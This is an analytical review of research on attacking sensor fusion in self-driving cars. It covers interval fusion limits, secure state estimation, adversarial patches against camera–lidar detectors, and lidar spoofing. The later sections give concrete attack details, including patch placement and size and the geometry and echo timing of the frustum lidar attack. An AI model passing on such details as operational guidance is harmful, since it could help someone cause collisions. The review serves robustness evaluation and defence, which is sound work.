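An older method, from Marzullo's *Tolerating Failures of Continuous-Valued Sensors* (1990), accounts for uncertainty by treating each reading as an interval that contains the true value as long as the sensor works. If at most s of p sensors have failed, the true value lies in at least p − s intervals. The fusion rule therefore finds every point that lies in at least p − s intervals and reports the shortest interval that covers all those points.

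Suppose a car is 20 metres away and one of three sensors may be corrupted. The camera gives 18 to 24 metres, the lidar 19.9 to 20.1, and the radar 19.5 to 20.5. At least two sensors agree on every point from 19.5 to 20.5 metres, so that is the fused interval. If an attacker shifts the radar interval to 23 to 24 metres, it still overlaps the camera's, and the fused interval widens to 19.9 to 24 metres. That interval still contains the true distance, but a planner that needs a precise distance loses most of the benefit of lidar.

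Having at least 2s + 1 sensors also limits this damage. Any point shared by p − s intervals lies in at least p − 2s intact ones, which is at least one when p is 2s + 1 or more. The fused result therefore cannot extend beyond the range that the intact sensors cover between them. With two sensors, one of which may be corrupted, a point needs to lie in only one interval to count, so the attacker can stretch the result as far as they like.

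Rushby (2002), in *Formal Verification of Marzullo's Sensor Fusion Interval*, used a computer proof checker to confirm that the fused interval always contains the correct value. He generally prefers a later rule by Schmid and Schossmaier, because small changes in the readings produce only small changes in its output. With Marzullo's rule, a small change in one reading can change the output a lot. In the example, moving the false radar interval to start at 24 metres keeps the result at 19.9 to 24 metres, but starting it one centimetre further away removes the overlap and shrinks the result to 19.9 to 20.1 metres. An attacker therefore does best with a false reading that only just overlaps the interval from the least precise intact sensor.

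In *Attack-resilient sensor fusion for safety-critical cyber-physical systems*, Radoslav Ivanov, Miroslav Pajic and Insup Lee apply Marzullo's method, which was designed for failures, to deliberate attacks. *A Secure Sensor Fusion Framework for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2021) applies a related method to the distance between vehicles. With N sensors and up to q corrupted, this method averages the readings in every group of N − q and measures how far the readings in each group differ from their average. For readings of 20.1, 19.9 and 35 metres, the first two differ from their average by 0.1 metres, while the readings in any pair that includes the third differ from their average by more than 7 metres. The method requires N − 2q ≥ 1, and the paper suggests adding sensors to critical systems to meet this condition.

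### Acting safely without knowing which sensor is right

A vehicle may not need to know its exact state if one action is safe in every state that fits the data. Tan and colleagues build a safety filter on this idea. It lists every state that could explain the data if at most s sensors were corrupted, then changes the planned control input as little as possible to make it safe for all of them. The list is finite if the state remains observable after any s sensors are removed, whereas recovering the exact state requires it to remain observable after any 2s are removed.

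The filter was tested in a simulation of a wheeled vehicle with five sensors: two for position and one each for heading, distance from a fixed point, and bearing from that point. Except in special cases, such as when the vehicle is standing still, any three sensors determine its state. The attacker controlled both position sensors and made them report a false path that obeyed the vehicle's equations of motion. A remote controller that relied on these two sensors steered the vehicle out of its permitted strip, but the vehicle stayed inside when the filter corrected the controller's commands.

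The guarantee depends on there always being an action that is safe in every state on the list, which Tan and colleagues note is generally difficult to verify beforehand. Suppose lidar shows a stopped car ahead and the camera shows an empty road. Braking is safe in both cases unless a lorry is following too closely. The filter therefore still lets an attacker cause unnecessary braking by corrupting one sensor, as would a rule that brakes whenever either sensor reports an object.

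*State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks* (2025) presents two methods that can recover the state "under proper conditions", even when an attacker controls more than half of the sensors. The earlier limit still holds. If half of the sensors report one state and the rest report another, it is impossible to tell from the data alone which is correct, so the conditions must exclude some of the attacks that the general theorem allows.

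### Which assumptions hold for camera and lidar

The strongest guarantees require a known model of how the state changes and of what each sensor would read in a given state. Engineers know how their own vehicle moves, but a pedestrian can stop or turn at any moment. The theory is also weaker for nonlinear systems. In *A secure state estimation algorithm for nonlinear systems under sensor attacks*, Chong, Sandberg and Hespanha (2020) give only a sufficient condition for recovering the state, so a system that fails it may or may not be vulnerable. *Secure estimator design for Lur'e-type systems with nonuniformly and synchronously sampled measurements* (2026) obtains an error bound for one class of nonlinear systems with unevenly timed readings, and the bound does not depend on the attack. But the result requires all sensors to take their readings at the same moments, and the cameras and lidar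 on the nuScenes cars ran at different rates.

The model of the sensors is the bigger problem. No equation gives the colour of every pixel for every possible street, which is why vehicles use trained networks to interpret images. One could treat the network's output as the sensor reading and its error as noise, but the guarantee then requires a limit on that error. The theorems also concern a fixed list of quantities, whereas the number of objects on a street is unknown and a hiding attack removes a pedestrian from the list.

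The theorems also need several sensors that measure the same quantity. If each modality counts as one sensor, the numbers look like this:

| Quantity | Modalities that measure it | Corrupted modalities the vehicle can detect | Corrupted modalities it can correct for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of a traffic light | camera | 0 | 0 |
| Outline of a pedestrian | camera, lidar | 1 | 0 |
| Distance to a car | camera (estimated), lidar, radar | 2 | 1 |

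A vehicle with only cameras and lidar can therefore at best detect that one of them is wrong. Cao and colleagues' argument that one uncorrupted source is enough holds for detecting an attack, but correcting it requires other information about which source to believe. Adding radar lets the vehicle correct distance errors, though only as precisely as the camera can estimate distance.

Counting every device separately would give the wrong answer, because cameras that see the same adversarial patch may all make the same mistake. Under the theorem, the attacker then controls all of those cameras, so a second or third camera adds little protection. Of Waymo's 23 sensors, 13 are cameras. They do not all face the same way, but in a simple majority vote they would overrule all the lidars and radars together.

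The theorem assumes that only a minority of sensors is corrupted. *Sparsity in control problems* justifies this assumption on the grounds that attackers have limited resources and that sensors in systems such as power grids and water networks are far apart. The distance argument does not apply to a car, whose sensors are all within a few metres of each other and observe the same objects. A single object whose shape misleads both camera and lidar corrupts both modalities, or two out of three if the car also has radar. In either case, the theorem provides no way to recover the truth.

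The theory is too pessimistic about perception in one respect. It assumes an attacker can make a corrupted sensor report anything, but a sticker can produce only some of the errors a camera could make, and a laser can place only some false points in a lidar scan. Fawzi and colleagues mention limiting the size of the false readings or the range of possible states, but they do not pursue the idea. Failing the 2s condition therefore proves that some sequence of false readings would succeed, but an attacker may be unable to produce that sequence on a road.

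Even a vehicle that meets the condition benefits only if its software makes use of it. A voting rule can compare the separate outputs of late fusion, but a deep-fusion network has no step that identifies the largest consistent group of sensors, so these theorems give no guarantee for its output. Proving such guarantees for the network requires different methods.

### When a network interprets the images

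Khazraei, Pfister and Pajic (2022), in *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems*, extend the analysis to vehicles that steer by a neural network. The network estimates part of the state from images, and its output is

P(z) = C_P x + v(x)

where z is the image, C_P x the part of the state it is meant to recover, and v(x) its error. They assume that the error stays below a fixed limit γ only near the conditions in which engineers collected the training data. Engineers cannot rely on γ for an image containing a pattern that someone computed to mislead the network, because that image lies outside those conditions.

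Khazraei and colleagues study an attacker who replaces the camera's images rather than adding a patch. The false images are those the camera would record if the vehicle were in a different state, for example with the car slightly to one side of its lane. The steering corrects the apparent error and moves the real car off course. They derive conditions under which such an attack can push a vehicle into an unsafe region while remaining almost impossible for any anomaly detector to notice. As the attacker's estimate of the vehicle's state approaches the true state, the probability that the attack goes unnoticed approaches one.

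A controller that quickly returns the vehicle to its intended path makes the attack harder to notice, because the false state also settles quickly into what looks like normal driving. Meanwhile, the real vehicle drifts away, and it drifts faster if its motion is unstable without control.

*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) finds a similar limit for learned controllers in mobile phone networks. If the system is not 2q-sparse observable, an attacker who controls q sensors can make an unsafe state produce the same readings as a safe one, so a safety monitor that relies on those readings cannot tell them apart. The controller is learned, but the sensors follow a known linear model, so the paper doesn't solve the problem of interpreting images.

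The attack that Khazraei and colleagues describe requires control of the whole image stream, far more than a printed pattern provides. It may also require false readings from other sensors. If the images show the car drifting left while an uncompromised motion sensor records it going straight, a detector can flag the conflict.

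## Experiments comparing early, deep and late fusion under attack

The theorems about corrupted sensors do not cover networks that learn how to combine camera and lidar data. Researchers study these networks by attacking several of them and comparing how far their scores fall. To measure the effect of the fusion design, they have to change only that design, which few studies have managed.

### Four versions of one detector

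In *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models* (2020, published at a computer vision conference in 2022), Wang, Wu and colleagues built four detectors from YOLOv4, a network that finds objects in an image in a single pass. The detectors drew two-dimensional boxes around cars, pedestrians and cyclists in the camera image. The team chose this task over 3D detection so that they could compare fusion directly with a camera-only detector.

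To feed lidar data to an image network, they projected the points onto the camera image and gave every pixel the depth of the nearest point. A further channel recorded how far away that point was, and so how much of the depth map was guesswork. The four versions differed in what they received:

- The camera-only version took the three colour channels.
- The lidar-only version took the two lidar channels.
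- The early-fusion version took all five channels stacked together.
- The deep-fusion version ran the colour and lidar channels through separate feature extractors, joined the features and passed them to shared layers that drew the boxes.

Wang and colleagues call the last version "late", but it joins features and not finished detections.

They trained all four on front-camera frames from the Waymo Open Dataset, starting from random weights, because weights from a network trained on photographs might have taught the fusion versions to ignore lidar. The test set was the first frame of each of 202 driving sequences. They then repeated the work on KITTI. On unattacked data the mean average precision (mAP) was:

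| Version | Waymo | KITTI |
|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 0.322 | 0.441 |
| Lidar only | 0.238 | 0.323 |
| Early fusion | 0.361 | 0.478 |
| Deep fusion | 0.350 | 0.450 |

The attacks were digital and white-box, and each changed one sensor's data. For the camera, the attacker looks for the change δ that does the following:

maximise L(f(x + δ ⊙ m, z), y)  subject to  |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

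Here x is the image, z the untouched lidar data, f the network, y the correct boxes, and L a measure of how badly the network places its boxes. The mask m limits where the attacker may make changes, and ε is the most any pixel value may change. Wang and colleagues searched for the perturbation δ by projected gradient descent, which repeatedly changes every pixel value by a small step in the direction that increases L, then trims any change larger than ε. In the lidar attacks, the attacker could move each point by up to γ metres. Each attack came in two forms, one covering the sensor's whole input and one confined to the boxes around cars, which is closer to what someone could do with a sticker.

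Under all four attacks, the fusion versions scored higher than the version that relied only on the attacked sensor. Early fusion did much better than deep fusion when the attacker could change the whole image, but the two scored almost the same under the other three attacks. Adversarial training largely removed early fusion's advantage against full-image attacks.

Early fusion may have this advantage because two of the five channels entering its first layer are still clean, whereas in the deep-fusion version one feature extractor receives only attacked pixels. But the experiment does not isolate this effect, because the deep-fusion version has two feature extractors and the early-fusion version has one, so the networks also differ in size.

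The near tie under car-box attacks is also hard to interpret because the score averages three classes, and these attacks alter only the pixels or points on cars. An attack that erased every car and nothing else would remove only the cars' third of the average, which limits how much the designs' scores can differ.

### The missing comparison with the intact sensor

Wang and colleagues conclude that fusion withstands single-sensor attacks better than a single sensor does. This holds if the attack targets that single sensor. But a camera-only car has nothing else to rely on when its camera is attacked, so it is an easy baseline to beat.

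A lidar-only detector is a harder baseline to beat, because image attacks don't affect it. Its score on the Waymo frames would stay at 0.238 however large ε became. Wang and colleagues describe all their models as "very bad" under the strongest full-image attacks, so the fusion models had probably fallen below the lidar-only score. If so, adding a camera raised accuracy in ordinary traffic but lowered it under attack. The same can happen with a late-fusion rule that requires both sensors to confirm an object.

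### Attacking a 3D detector through its camera

In *Sensor Adversarial Traits*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2021) tested one detector, AVOD, in more detail. They chose this deep-fusion network for 3D object detection because it was among the most accurate open-source models on KITTI. They left out cascaded designs, which automatically fail when an attack on the image detector succeeds.

A detector like AVOD proposes many overlapping boxes for each object and reports the one with the highest score. The attack lowers that box's score by changing the image, leaving the lidar data unchanged. When the box drops out, the next-best box takes its place, and the attack continues until no box scores above the threshold. A penalty on the size of the change keeps it small, but there is no fixed limit like ε.

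On 3,000 KITTI samples, this hid 94% of the vehicles and 97% of the pedestrians and cyclists that AVOD had detected. Creation attacks succeeded 89% of the time for vehicles and 91% for pedestrians and cyclists. Park and colleagues had already discarded every candidate box that contained no lidar points, so this simple check would not have removed the false objects. They also computed a single patch to paste onto the image of any vehicle. It worked 64% of the time, while a patch of random noise never worked.

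AVOD produced these results even though it relies heavily on its lidar. Park and colleagues paired each of 600 images with each of 600 lidar scans, giving 360,000 combinations, nearly all mismatched. Judged against the lidar scans, AVOD still identified 91% of the objects correctly. It could therefore usually find a car in the lidar data even when the photograph showed a different street, but a faint computed change to the correct photograph made it miss the car. How much a network relies on a sensor when processing ordinary data can be a poor guide to what an attacker can do through that sensor.

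Creating an object required a larger median change per pixel (more than 1.3) than hiding one (about 0.28). Park and colleagues take this as further evidence that AVOD favours lidar, and they call the image input AVOD's "Achilles' heel".

For AVOD, this disproves the claim that fusion defeats attacks on a single sensor, at least when the attacker knows the network and can edit its images directly. Park and colleagues did not attack a camera-only version for comparison, so their results do not show whether fusion made the attack harder. Their high success rates are therefore compatible with Wang and colleagues' finding that fusion helps. Park and colleagues measured whether an attacker can eventually succeed, while Wang and colleagues measured how much accuracy survives a limited change.

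The two groups disagree about which sensor matters more. Park and colleagues say that AVOD's heavier reliance on lidar contradicts Wang and colleagues' findings, and suggest that the YOLOv4 versions behaved differently because they were not originally designed as fusion models. But when Wang and colleagues attacked AVOD on KITTI, they found both inputs very vulnerable, lidar more so. They attribute the difference between the networks to how each represents lidar data. AVOD uses a bird's-eye view, which preserves a small shift in each point, whereas projecting the points onto an image and filling the gaps smooths some of the shift away. This explanation is more specific than Park and colleagues', and one could test it by training the same network on both representations.

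### From lidar to radar

Later work covers more sensors and more kinds of attack. In *Unity is Strength?*, Jin, Lu and colleagues (2024) benchmarked seven fusion models and five single-sensor models for 3D detection against five types of lidar attack and six types of camera attack. They based the corrupted data on physical attacks against the sensors, which ties attack strength more closely to what equipment can do than a limit on pixel values does. However, models from different research groups usually differ in their feature extractors and training as well as in how they combine sensors, so it is easier to rank detectors with such a benchmark than to explain the ranking.

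Zhou and colleagues compared five published camera-radar networks on nuScenes, two for object detection and three for depth estimation. They wanted to include early fusion but found no open-source model. All five networks combine learned features, and one of the detectors, RADIANT, also combines detections. The camera attacks were blurs and lens distortions, and the radar attacks moved, removed or added points. None of the attacks used knowledge of the networks.

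Strong Gaussian blur cut RADIANT's mAP from 0.363 to 0.272 and the other detector, CRN's, from 0.473 to 0.353. Most of the other strong camera attacks lowered each detector's mAP by about as much, and increasing the blur further made little difference. This is probably because Zhou and colleagues altered only the front camera's images, while the nuScenes cars carry six cameras. A loss of about a quarter may therefore be close to the most this experiment could produce, and blurring all six views would probably lower mAP much more.

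Attacks on radar lowered the scores much less than attacks on the camera. Removing 70% of the radar points lowered RADIANT's mAP from 0.380 to 0.370 and CRN's from 0.575 to 0.559. The unattacked scores differ from those in the camera experiments, so something besides the attacked sensor must have changed. Adding 10% false points raised both scores by less than 0.01, which suggests that differences this small mean little.

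Zhou and colleagues explain that such detectors commonly propose objects from the image first and keep only the radar returns that match a proposal. This discards most false returns, but it also limits how much radar can help when the camera misses a pedestrian, because the pedestrian's radar returns have no proposal to match. The network's resistance to radar attacks may therefore come from the same design choice that exposes it to camera attacks.

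In the depth-estimation results, whether DORN or Cam&mmWave was more accurate depended on the type of blur. With strong Gaussian blur, DORN had a mean absolute error of 4.7 and Cam&mmWave one of 10.5. With strong rotational blur, the errors were 10.8 and 9.0, respectively. Testing only one kind of blur would not have revealed this reversal.

### Systems that drive from end to end

An end-to-end driving system is a network trained to turn sensor data directly into a path or into steering and braking commands. Researchers can run one in the driving simulator CARLA to see whether an attack causes a crash. The usual driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each offence. Hitting another vehicle, for instance, multiplies the score by 0.6, and running a red light by 0.7.

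Tao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion*, made an unusually well-controlled comparison. They gave every system the same type of feature extractor, the same training data and the same output layers, and varied how the camera and lidar features came together. One system joined them with fixed, equal weights. Another, TransFuser, used cross-attention at several stages, so that the features of each sensor could influence the processing of the other's. The tests simulated faults such as mud on a lens or a blocked section of the lidar's view, with no attacker choosing the worst case. The average driving scores over three runs were:

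| System | Camera corrupted | Lidar corrupted | Both corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted sensor alone | 18.4 | 16.8 | not applicable |
| Equal-weight fusion | 14.7 | 16.2 | 10.8 |
| TransFuser | 32.1 | 36.4 | 24.5 |

Equal-weight fusion scored slightly lower than the corrupted sensor alone, but with standard deviations of around 6 points, the gap could be chance. TransFuser's lead is much larger. Both methods are deep fusion as defined here, so how a network joins features can matter at least as much as the stage at which it joins them. Tao and colleagues' own system, which estimates how reliable each region of the data is before joining the features, scored 42.6, 44.9 and 38.2. As with Wang and colleagues' detectors, the comparison lacks a system that uses only the intact sensor.

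*AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) compared TransFuser and InterFuser, which both combine camera and lidar data using transformers, a type of network built around attention. The attacks changed only the camera images. One imitated the blur that sound waves can cause in a camera, another imitated the coloured strips that electromagnetic interference puts across the image, and a third made small computed changes that fill the image with ghost objects. With blur in every frame, TransFuser's score fell from 100 to 0.13 and InterFuser's from 74 to 1.5.

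InterFuser outperformed TransFuser in 13 of the 18 attack settings, did worse in four and tied in one. Sahu and colleagues attribute this to InterFuser's safety controller, which restricts the commands the system can issue. If they are right, the advantage comes from a step after perception rather than from how the sensors are combined, but they did not test this by removing the controller.

The individual scores are also erratic. TransFuser scored 0.26 with severe interference in every frame, a perfect 100 with it in every fourth frame, and 21.6 with it in every eleventh. InterFuser scored 100 under three of the attacks but only 74 without any, because it drove so cautiously that it ran out of time. All the tests used a single 1,130-metre route, on which running one red light lowers a score of 100 to 70. The collapse under continuous blur is too large to be a chance result of using one route,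 but most of the smaller gaps between the two systems could be.

### Why the rankings conflict

Wang and colleagues measure the camera budget ε in units of pixel intensity and the lidar budget γ in metres, and they warn that the two are not directly comparable. For adversarial training, they used ε = 2 and γ = 0.3. A change of 2 on a scale from 0 to 255 is practically invisible, while 0.3 metres is 15 times the stated accuracy of the lidar on the nuScenes cars. Neither figure measures how hard the change would be to produce on a road, so there is no common scale for comparing them. If a camera attack does more damage than a lidar attack, choosing a smaller ε or a larger γ can often reverse the result.

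The choice can also change which fusion design looks better. Suppose design A loses 0.02 mAP for each unit of ε and 0.5 for each metre of γ, while design B loses 0.04 and 0.2. The attacker picks whichever sensor does more damage:

| Budgets | Worst loss, design A | Worst loss, design B |
|---|---|---|
| ε = 5 or γ = 0.3 m | 0.15 (lidar) | 0.20 (camera) |
| ε = 2 or γ = 0.6 m | 0.30 (lidar) | 0.12 (lidar) |

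Design A is more robust under the budgets in the top row and design B under those in the bottom row, although neither network has changed. Comparing two designs under the same image attack avoids this problem. With lidar, the same γ can still mean a different attack for each design, because a bird's-eye view preserves shifts that a depth map partly smooths away.

An attack may fail because the network is robust or because the search for damaging changes was poor. When Wang and colleagues computed image changes on one network and applied them to another, the changes did less damage than those computed on the target itself. For lidar, the transferred attacks were about as ineffective as the direct ones. If full knowledge of a network gives the attacker no advantage, either the network makes little use of that input or the search isn't finding the damaging changes. Wang and colleagues suspect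 that early fusion on KITTI, which was extremely robust to lidar attacks, makes little use of lidar. But the depth map depends on which point is nearest to each pixel, and this can switch abruptly as points move, which makes a gradient search harder. Their results do not rule out either explanation.

The choice of score is another source of disagreement. Under strong Gaussian blur, CRN has a higher mAP than RADIANT (0.353 against 0.272), but both lose about 25% of their original mAP, so CRN is no better at resisting the attack. Remaining accuracy matters to someone buying a detector, while relative loss is more useful to someone studying fusion, because it helps separate the effect of the attack from the quality of the original network.

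Models with the same fusion label can also differ in design. According to *Understanding the Robustness of 3D Object Detection with Bird's-Eye-View Representations* (2023), some networks, including BEVFusion, use an estimated depth map to place image features in space, while others use cross-attention to look up features in the image. Cheng and colleagues found that two BEVFusion models were sensitive to image changes almost anywhere in the scene, while other deep-fusion models were sensitive mainly to changes at the objects.

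### What a fair comparison would hold constant

To attribute a difference to the fusion design, an experiment would have to keep these the same for every network:

- the task, the output layers and the score
- the type and total size of the feature extractors, and their starting weights
- the training data, including any corrupted examples
- the test scenes and the objects under attack
- the limit on changes to the raw sensor data, before any conversion to a depth map or bird's-eye view
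- the attacker's knowledge and the amount of computation spent on each attack

Zhou and colleagues applied identical blurs to every network, which makes sense for a disturbance that doesn't depend on the target. A computed pattern does depend on its target, so using the same one everywhere would favour every network except the one it was computed on. The attacker should compute a new pattern for each design under the same limit, as Wang and colleagues did in their main experiments. Transferring one pattern between systems is useful for testing whether an attacker needs to know which system a car runs. *Agent-OBJ* (2026) points out that researchers have rarely tested computed 3D objects in this way.

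Experiments should report results for each sensor alone, both attacked and intact, and for a range of attack budgets rather than one. Training each design several times would show how much of a gap like that between 0.361 and 0.350 is due to chance. Driving systems should be tested on more than one route. Sahu and colleagues used only one of the 36 in the CARLA benchmark.

The largest gap in these controlled comparisons is the absence of true late fusion. Both Wang and colleagues and Tao and colleagues tested a network that joins features and called it late fusion. Wang and colleagues could have built a true late-fusion system with little extra work by combining the boxes from the camera-only and lidar-only detectors they had already trained on the same data.

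## Attacks on one sensor that defeat camera–lidar fusion

An attacker on the street can do less than someone who edits recorded sensor data, so two research groups studied attacks that someone could make from outside the car. Cheng and colleagues attacked only the camera, using printed patches, and Hallyburton and colleagues attacked only the lidar, using false points that a laser adds to the scan. Both groups defeated every fusion system they tested, although fusion mostly stopped a simpler lidar attack that Hallyburton and colleagues tried first.

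### Finding the vulnerable parts of an image

Cheng and colleagues tested six fusion detectors and one camera-only detector, BEVFormer, on nuScenes. They first looked for the places in an image where a change does the most damage. Trying a patch at every position would take too long, so they had a computer work out the pattern and its position together. A mask M again marks where the pattern p replaces the image, but it no longer has a fixed shape. Each of its entries can take any value from 0, which leaves the image alone, to 1, which replaces it with the pattern p. Over 2,000 steps, the computer adjusts both p and M to minimise

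mean(score²) + λ · mean(M²)

The first term falls as the detector's confidence scores fall. The second rises with the amount of the image that the attack replaces, and λ sets the balance between them. The finished mask is therefore a sensitivity map, with high values only where replacing pixels lowers the scores enough to offset the increase in the second term.

A sensitivity map can highlight even an empty stretch of road, if a pattern there would disrupt the detection of objects elsewhere in the scene. The more familiar heat maps, which show the pixels that contributed to a network's decision, usually highlight the cars and pedestrians themselves.

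Cheng and colleagues call a network object-sensitive if the mask is on average more than three times as high on objects as on the background, and globally sensitive otherwise. Two networks named BEVFusion, one from MIT and one from Peking University (PKU), were globally sensitive. The other four fusion networks and BEVFormer were object-sensitive. To check this, they placed small patches on the road and on pedestrians in one image. The road patch disrupted BEVFusion-PKU but not DeepInteraction, an object-sensitive network. The patch on the pedestrians lowered the pedestrians' scores in both networks.

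### A patch on the road and a patch on a car

For the main road test, Cheng and colleagues chose a recording in which the car waits at a traffic light. They used the first 245 frames to compute a patch measuring 2 by 2.5 metres, lying on the road 7 metres ahead, and tested it on the other 245. In a second recording, they attached a patch of one square metre to the back of a vehicle ahead, covering about a ninth of its rear. The 375 test frames therefore come from only two scenes. The results were:

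| Detector | mAP, no patch | mAP, patch on road | Target's score, no patch | Target's score, patch on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion-PKU | 0.824 | 0.353 | 0.712 | 0.168 |
| BEVFusion-MIT | 0.886 | 0.553 | 0.714 | 0.219 |
| TransFusion | 0.758 | 0.759 | 0.655 | 0.070 |
| DeepInteraction | 0.807 | 0.808 | 0.658 | 0.110 |
| UVTR | 0.850 | 0.862 | 0.894 | 0.189 |
| PointAugmenting | 0.724 | 0.716 | 0.734 | 0.177 |
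| BEVFormer (camera only) | 0.519 | 0.514 | 0.955 | 0.095 |

The road patch harmed pedestrian detection most. In BEVFusion-PKU, average precision for pedestrians fell from 0.990 to 0.242. The other four fusion networks' scores hardly changed, but that can't be attributed to fusion, because the camera-only BEVFormer's scores hardly changed either.

The patch would probably not have affected a lidar-only detector, which would be only slightly less accurate in ordinary traffic. BEVFusion-PKU scores 0.649 mAP on nuScenes when trained on lidar alone and 0.679 with both sensors. But adding the camera also made the network vulnerable to an attack that removed more than half of its mAP in the test scene.

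The patch on the target worked against all seven detectors. Across the six fusion networks, the target's average score fell from 0.728 to 0.156, well below the detection threshold of 0.3. The scores of other objects hardly changed. For these six networks, the result disproves the claim that fusion defeats attacks on a single sensor.

The evidence that fusion made this attack harder is slight. BEVFormer's score fell by 90% and the fusion networks' scores fell by 79% on average, but all ended below the threshold. A more informative test would find the smallest patch that hides the vehicle from each detector. Cheng and colleagues varied the patch size in CARLA, but only for DeepInteraction. A patch half a metre square lowered the target's score from 0.682 to 0.191 at 8 metres, but only from 0.643 to 0.402 at 10 metres. The one-metre patch still worked at 15 metres.

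### How a false image feature outweighs the lidar

Both BEVFusion networks process the image with a Swin Transformer, whose attention layers let the features at one place in the image depend on distant pixels. A patch on the road can therefore change the features computed for a pedestrian several metres away, which is the first step towards the network missing the pedestrian. The object-sensitive networks mostly use ResNet, which builds features from small neighbourhoods, typically 3 by 3 pixels.

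Cheng and colleagues tested this explanation by retraining BEVFusion-MIT with a ResNet in place of the Swin Transformer. The sensitive regions then concentrated more on the objects. This suggests that the vulnerability to road patches comes from the image network rather than from how the sensors are fused. However, they compared only the sensitivity maps and did not report repeating the road attack.

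When BEVFusion projects the image features onto the bird's-eye-view grid, a corrupted feature from the pedestrian's pixels lands in or near the cell that holds the pedestrian's lidar features. In a simplified version of the next layer that Cheng and colleagues give, each fused feature is a weighted sum of image features a and lidar features b. If the patch changes the image feature a₁ by Δ, every fused feature cᵢ becomes

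cᵢ′ = cᵢ + wᵢ₁ · Δ

where wᵢ₁ is the weight that the network gives to a₁. Later layers also combine neighbouring cells, which spreads the error further across the grid.

Suppose the camera and lidar features for a pedestrian both equal 1 and have weights of 0.3 and 0.7, so the fused feature is also 1. If the patch pushes the camera feature to −2, the fused feature drops to 0.3 × (−2) + 0.7 × 1 = 0.1. This removes almost all the evidence for a pedestrian, even though the lidar data are intact and the lidar has more than twice the camera's weight. The weight scales the change in the camera feature but doesn't limit how large that change can be. In a majority vote, by contrast, each sensor counts once, however extreme its reading.

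Cheng and colleagues did not attack a late-fusion system. A patch in such a system would change only the camera's list of objects, and they expect the outcome to depend on how much weight the system gives each sensor's list.

### From recorded frames to a real street

For the physical test, Cheng and colleagues photographed three people standing near the printed road patch. They replaced the front-camera images in 30 nuScenes frames with these photographs and kept the original lidar data. The people stood roughly where pedestrians had stood in the original recording, so the lidar data still showed someone in about the right places. The average pedestrian score was 0.673 with the original images, 0.672 with new photographs without the patch, and 0.217 with the patch.

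The middle figure is an important control because it shows that mixing new photographs with old lidar data did not by itself lower the scores. Reusing the lidar data is also reasonable for a flat sheet on the road. But the old scan may not line up exactly with the new photographs, and the patch might be less effective if both sensors had recorded the same people at the same moment.

The attacker needs white-box access and a recording of the junction in advance. The main patch worked on traffic that was not in the training frames, but Cheng and colleagues computed and tested it at the same junction, so they did not show that it would work elsewhere.

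The patch also works only at short range. A larger patch, 3 by 5 metres, cut BEVFusion-PKU's mAP by 59% at 9 metres, by 9% at 9.5 metres and by almost nothing at 10 metres. Cheng and colleagues suggest that a distant patch covers too few pixels, but moving it from 9 to 9.5 metres shrinks its image by only about 15%, which seems too little to explain such a sudden loss of effect.

A car travelling at 30 km/h goes from 9 metres to 7 metres in a quarter of a second, so the patch would affect only a few frames before the car got closer than any distance tested. The danger is clearer when a car has stopped in front of the patch and is about to pull away while someone crosses.

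Cheng and colleagues noted that open-source driving systems such as Autoware at the time used late fusion rather than the networks they attacked. That has since changed. *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues, 2025) describes BEVFusion as widely used in industry-grade driving software, including Autoware.

### False lidar points that fusion rejects

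Hallyburton and colleagues gave their black-box attacker up to 200 false lidar points per scan. In the simpler attack, which they call naive, the attacker places a car-shaped cluster of points 5 to 8 metres ahead of the vehicle without considering what the camera sees there. This regularly caused three lidar-only detectors to report a false car once the cluster had 60 or more points.

Fusion stopped most of these attacks without any added defence, with success rates generally below 5% against Frustum PointNets, Frustum ConvNet and AVOD. The first two are cascaded and look for lidar points only where the camera's detector has found an object. AVOD is a deep-fusion network and also resisted most of the attacks, so rejecting isolated points does not require an explicit rule that both sensors must agree.

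EPNet, another deep-fusion network, remained vulnerable. Nearly 40% of the objects it reported on unattacked KITTI data were false, and Hallyburton and colleagues think this tendency explains its vulnerability. Fusion alone therefore does not guarantee even this much protection.

### The geometry of the frustum attack

In the frustum attack, the attacker places false lidar points in front of or behind a real car, inside the pyramid of space that extends from the camera through the car's rectangle in the image. The camera records a car in that direction but cannot measure its distance, so the false points seem to agree with the image.

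In the image from a camera with a focal length of 1,140 pixels, mounted 1.5 metres above the road, a car 1.8 metres wide and 1.5 metres tall, 10 metres straight ahead, fills a rectangle about 205 pixels wide and 171 pixels high. A car of the same size 20 metres straight ahead would fill a rectangle half as wide and half as high, entirely inside the first. False lidar points that imitate the farther car therefore project onto pixels that show the real one.

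The frustum is 3.6 metres wide at 20 metres, which leaves the attacker 0.9 metres to spare on either side of the false car. The false points must also lie in the same direction as the real car. If the real car is 2 metres to the right, its rectangle runs from about column 925 to column 1,131 of the image. False points at 20 metres must be about 4 metres to the right to land in the middle of that rectangle. At only 2 metres to the right, they would land around column 914, just outside it. To place a point at 20 metres rather than 10, the attacker must make the forged echo arrive about 67 nanoseconds later than an echo from the real car would.

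The image contains some evidence against the false position, because a vehicle that fills 205 columns at 20 metres would have to be 3.6 metres wide, twice the width of the car in the example. A network could learn to detect this mismatch, but the networks Hallyburton and colleagues attacked did not rely on it enough to reject the points.

The points from the real car remain in the scan, but whether the system still detects that car depends on the design. Frustum PointNets fits one 3D box to each rectangle in the image, so if it chooses the false cluster, it loses the real car. In one example, a car 25 metres away had 238 genuine points, and 20 false points about 7 metres behind it moved the detected box. In another, 65 false points moved the detected position of a car with 492 genuine points from 16 metres to 20, 24 or 27 metres, depending on where the attacker placed them. Other designs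 can report both the real car and a false one.

A random cluster of false points worked about as well as points forming the outline of a car, so the attack can tolerate a less precise laser.

### What the success rates measure

Hallyburton and colleagues simulated more than 75 million attacks on seven detectors, using cars from KITTI. For each car they varied the number of false points from 2 to 200 and placed them from 10 metres in front of it to 30 metres behind. They call a car attackable if at least one combination works. For cars between 15 and 40 metres away, the results for creating a false object were:

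| Detectors | Design | Isolated false points | False points in the frustum |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars, PointRCNN, PIXOR | lidar only | high success with 60 or more points | nearly 100% of cars attackable |
| Frustum PointNets, Frustum ConvNet | cascaded | generally below 5% | nearly 100% attackable |
| AVOD | deep | generally below 5% | nearly 100% attackable |
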